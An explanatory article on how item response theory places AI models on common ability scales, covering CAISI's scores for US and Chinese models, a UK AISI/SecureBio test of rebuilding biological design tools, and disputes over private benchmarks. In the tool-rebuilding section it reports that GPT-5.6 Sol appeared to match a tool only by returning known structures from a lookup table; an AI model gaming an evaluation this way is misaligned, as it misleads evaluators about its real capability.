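The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of right and wrong answers.

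Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they answered none of the same questions, as long as something links their tests. In a new example with the invented models Alder and Birch, Alder was tested only on an easy set of questions and Birch only on a hard set. A third model, Cedar, was tested on both sets, so its results link the two tests.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80% | Not taken |
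| Birch | Not taken | 50% |
| Cedar | 50% | 20% |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Cedar's odds are 1 to 1 on the easy set and 1 to 4 on the hard set, so the hard questions cut a model's odds to a quarter. Alder's odds are 4 to 1 on the easy set, so they should be 1 to 1 on the hard set, or 50%, which is what Birch scored. Alder and Birch are therefore equally able, although their scores are 30 points apart. Without Cedar's results on both sets, nobody could tell whether Birch scored lower because its test was harder or because it was a weaker model.

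### CAISI's scale

CAISI multiplies abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving any given task:

Ratio of odds = 10^(gap in points / 400)

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted the statistical model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. It published scores for four of the AI models, with 95% margins. The last column applies the formula to a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time.

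| Model | CAISI's score | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 17% |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which means its odds of success are about 14 times as high. On the example task, GPT-5.5's odds are 4 to 1, so DeepSeek's are about 0.28 to 1, or a 22% chance of success. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap could be anywhere from about 420 to 500 points, and DeepSeek's chance from 18% to 26%. The same lead makes less difference to success rates on an easy task. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, DeepSeek should succeed about 88% of the time.

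CAISI used the method to fill gaps in its own data. GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, because of technical problems with the run. In one hacking test, CAISI gave DeepSeek only some of the tasks and estimated from those that it would score 32% on the full test.

None of the separate tests below shows a 14-fold difference in odds. The ratios come from the scores on each test, using the extra decimal place that CAISI gave for most scores in July.

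| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 70.5% | 32% | 5.1 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78.0% | 43.8% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5% | 90.4% | 2.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81.0% | 73.6% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79.0% | 73.5% | 1.4 |

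This is partly because each test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the questions in the easy half of a test and 59% in the hard half, for a total of 79%. A model with one-fourteenth of GPT-5.5's odds of solving each question would solve 88% of the easy half and 9% of the hard half, for a total of 48%. The results on ARC-AGI-2 were close to this.

The gap was much smaller on FrontierScience, where GPT-5.5 also scored 79% but DeepSeek was less than six points behind. Perhaps most of that test's questions are either very easy or nearly impossible for both models, which would hide a large difference in ability. Or DeepSeek may be closer to GPT-5.5 in science than in hacking or software. Either way, the 14-fold figure is a poor guide to the models' knowledge of biology. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, so natural science made up a fifth of the overall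 score, and biology was only part of that fifth.

### What government scores leave out

CAISI reported in July that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. CAISI based this on 15 benchmarks: four on hacking, three on software, five on science and general knowledge, and three on mathematics. None was a dedicated biology test, and CAISI used its sensitive biology questions only to test safeguards, so the overall comparison does not measure the models' ability to help with biological weapons.

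CAISI's other assessments have the same gap. Its late 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software, science, mathematics and censorship. UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on hacking alone.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, also covered only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted at the time. They estimated Kimi K3's place on the scale from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. If those were pass-or-fail tasks of equal difficulty, a model that solved a third of them would have a 95% margin of error of roughly ±110 points, about four times the margin on DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score. Both agencies warned that Kimi K3's interval was wider than the other models'.

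CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, also tests models. In July 2025 it released safety evaluations that sorted 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai into risk levels. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, most results in its later report are anonymized, so readers can't match them to particular models.

### A government result in biology

In October 2026, UK AISI, a government body, published results for Chinese and US models side by side on a biological task. AISI and SecureBio asked four models to rebuild specialised AI tools that scientists use to design proteins and other molecules. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers limit access to such tools to prevent misuse, but that this achieves little if a coding agent can recreate them from a published description.

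*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could rebuild two existing tools. One was ProteinMPNN, a public tool that proposes protein sequences for a given shape, and the other was an unnamed commercial tool that designs molecules. Each model received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. It then had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's, averaged over three attempts.

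| Model | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Unnamed tool, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 100.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 99.9% |

Kimi K3 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on ProteinMPNN, and both were behind Claude Opus 5. With the full paper, Kimi K3's three attempts ranged from 80.9% to 97.7%, so its small lead over GPT-5.6 Sol there is not evidence that it is better. The unnamed tool was so easy that it did not separate the models.

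No model clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, which generates new protein structures. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its best attempts, but the structures it generated had an unnaturally narrow range of shapes. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original only because it returned known structures from a lookup table. Kimi K3 scored zero in all three attempts with the abstract.

This test measures skill at machine learning at least as much as knowledge of biology, and it isn't a weapons test. The researchers chose the strongest models that would attempt the task. Claude Fable 5 refused, so the comparison may understate the US lead. Still, the comparison is better matched than most because all four models had the same data, time, hardware and agent software.

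### SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index

The Bio Capabilities Index is the closest thing to CAISI's scale for biology. According to SecureBio, it uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe that method. They predict a model's average score on a whole benchmark, where CAISI predicts the result on each task:

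Score of model m on benchmark b = σ(αᵦ × (Cₘ − Dᵦ))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Scores rise slowly on a benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty, so its α is low.

Ho and colleagues fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those scores would link it only loosely to the other models. Some of the scores came from outside testers with different setups. SecureBio can avoid many of these problems by running its own tests on every model.

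A drawback of averaging is that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves makes it count twice without adding information. SecureBio's tests of virology, molecular biology and work with human pathogens have much in common. If the index treats them as three separate benchmarks, a model that is good at this kind of question gains three times.

Index points also have no natural meaning. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then places every other model relative to those two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that tying ability to something outside the tests, such as how long a task takes a person, makes scores easier to interpret but makes it harder to combine many benchmarks. A government couldn't tell from a five-point lead on a biology index how much more a novice could do with the leading model.

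SecureBio's announcement gives no index scores for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or GLM models. It estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by about four months, but this may not be a separate finding about biology. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* says Epoch AI reported the same lag for general ability, equal to eight points on Epoch AI's index, using a generous definition of catching up. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of tests and the definition of a lag can therefore matter as much as the statistics.

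### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that each model has one ability that applies to every question. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4 contradict this assumption. Kimi led by 83.8% to 78.8% on graduate-level science and by 84.3% to 66.7% on competition mathematics, while Opus led by 66.7% to 56.2% on fixing software and by 66.7% to 50.5% on a hacking test. A single ability value for each model cannot reproduce both Kimi's leads and Opus's. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting a separate scale for hacking, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 rather than GPT-5.2.

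Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, but they found that it predicts scores fairly well. They mention an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness", of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. *Messier* (2026) offers some support for a single scale, because fitting the simple formula to a different mix of benchmarks produced a ranking in line with Epoch AI's. But rankings can broadly agree across dozens of models and still have large errors for one model in one subject. A biology scale needs its own check, such as testing whether scores for laboratory troubleshooting predict scores for computer-based design.

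The formula also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. A virology question with a photograph is impossible for the text-only GLM-5.2 but may be easy for GPT-5.5. Testers could find less obvious cases by estimating each question's difficulty twice, once from Chinese models' answers and once from US models' answers. They would then need to examine any question whose difficulty ranking differed greatly between the two groups.

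Human judgments of difficulty are not an adequate substitute for estimates based on models' answers. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, describes such estimates for each question on GPQA Diamond, based on 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The models found chemistry questions harder than biology or physics questions, so a gap between two strong models on this test may come mostly from chemistry.

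Leaked questions raise a model's estimated ability because it can answer them from memory. A much higher score on a public test than on a private one in the same subject can be a sign of leaks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench, while the US model GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41%. The simplest explanation for both drops is that PortBench is harder, and their similar size gives no sign that leaks helped DeepSeek more than they helped GPT-5.4 mini.

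A model's refusals can distort other models' scores as well as its own. Suppose a filter had blocked half of the hard questions that Cedar would have answered correctly, so that it scored 10% on the hard set instead of 20%. The hard set would then seem to cut the odds of a correct answer to a ninth instead of a quarter. Birch, which took only the hard set, would appear to lead Alder by about 140 points on CAISI's scale, although neither model's answers had changed. CAISI reduced this problem by testing US models' abilities with their filters off. In biology, some US models refused large parts of SecureBio's question sets. A scale that counted those refusals as wrong answers would make the questions look harder than they are and overstate the ability of the Chinese models that answered them.

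Such errors matter more when there are fewer useful questions. Ellison and colleagues used item response theory to identify hard tasks that were still informative. A biology scale for the strongest models would depend on those tasks, which are probably also among the most likely to trigger a filter.

### The dispute over private benchmarks

Outsiders can't rerun a private test, so they can't check its questions, its answer key or how the tester ran it. This matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro because its gaps with GPT-5.5 were by far the largest on three tests: PortBench, which is private; ARC-AGI-2, which used a set of puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen; and a hacking test, where CAISI estimated the score from part of the test. DeepSeek could not rerun PortBench or that ARC-AGI-2 set to defend its model.

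The same problem came up with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, citing standard benchmarks. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test that Z.ai can't run.

CAISI's defence is that private questions can't have leaked into a model's training data, and that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing results. The first point is strong, because developers can train on public questions by accident or on purpose. Committing in advance rules out picking tests after the fact to make a model look bad, but a tester can still choose a suite that gives heavy weight to subjects in which US models are strong. The suite also changes between reports. ARC-AGI-2 counted toward the overall scores in May but was not among the 15 benchmarks CAISI used in July.

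Private questions may not stay private, either. CAISI sends its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services but runs Chinese models on its own servers, so any questions that leaked through testing would be more likely to reach US developers.

Testers have a further reason to keep biology questions secret, because some would be hazardous to publish. But item response theory can be applied without the text of the questions, using only a table that shows whether each model got each numbered question right, got it wrong or refused to answer. CAISI could publish such a table for PortBench, and SecureBio could publish one for VCT. Outsiders still couldn't check the answer keys, but they could refit the scale, drop suspicious questions, and see whether the gap between a Chinese model and a US one depends on how the tester treated refusals.
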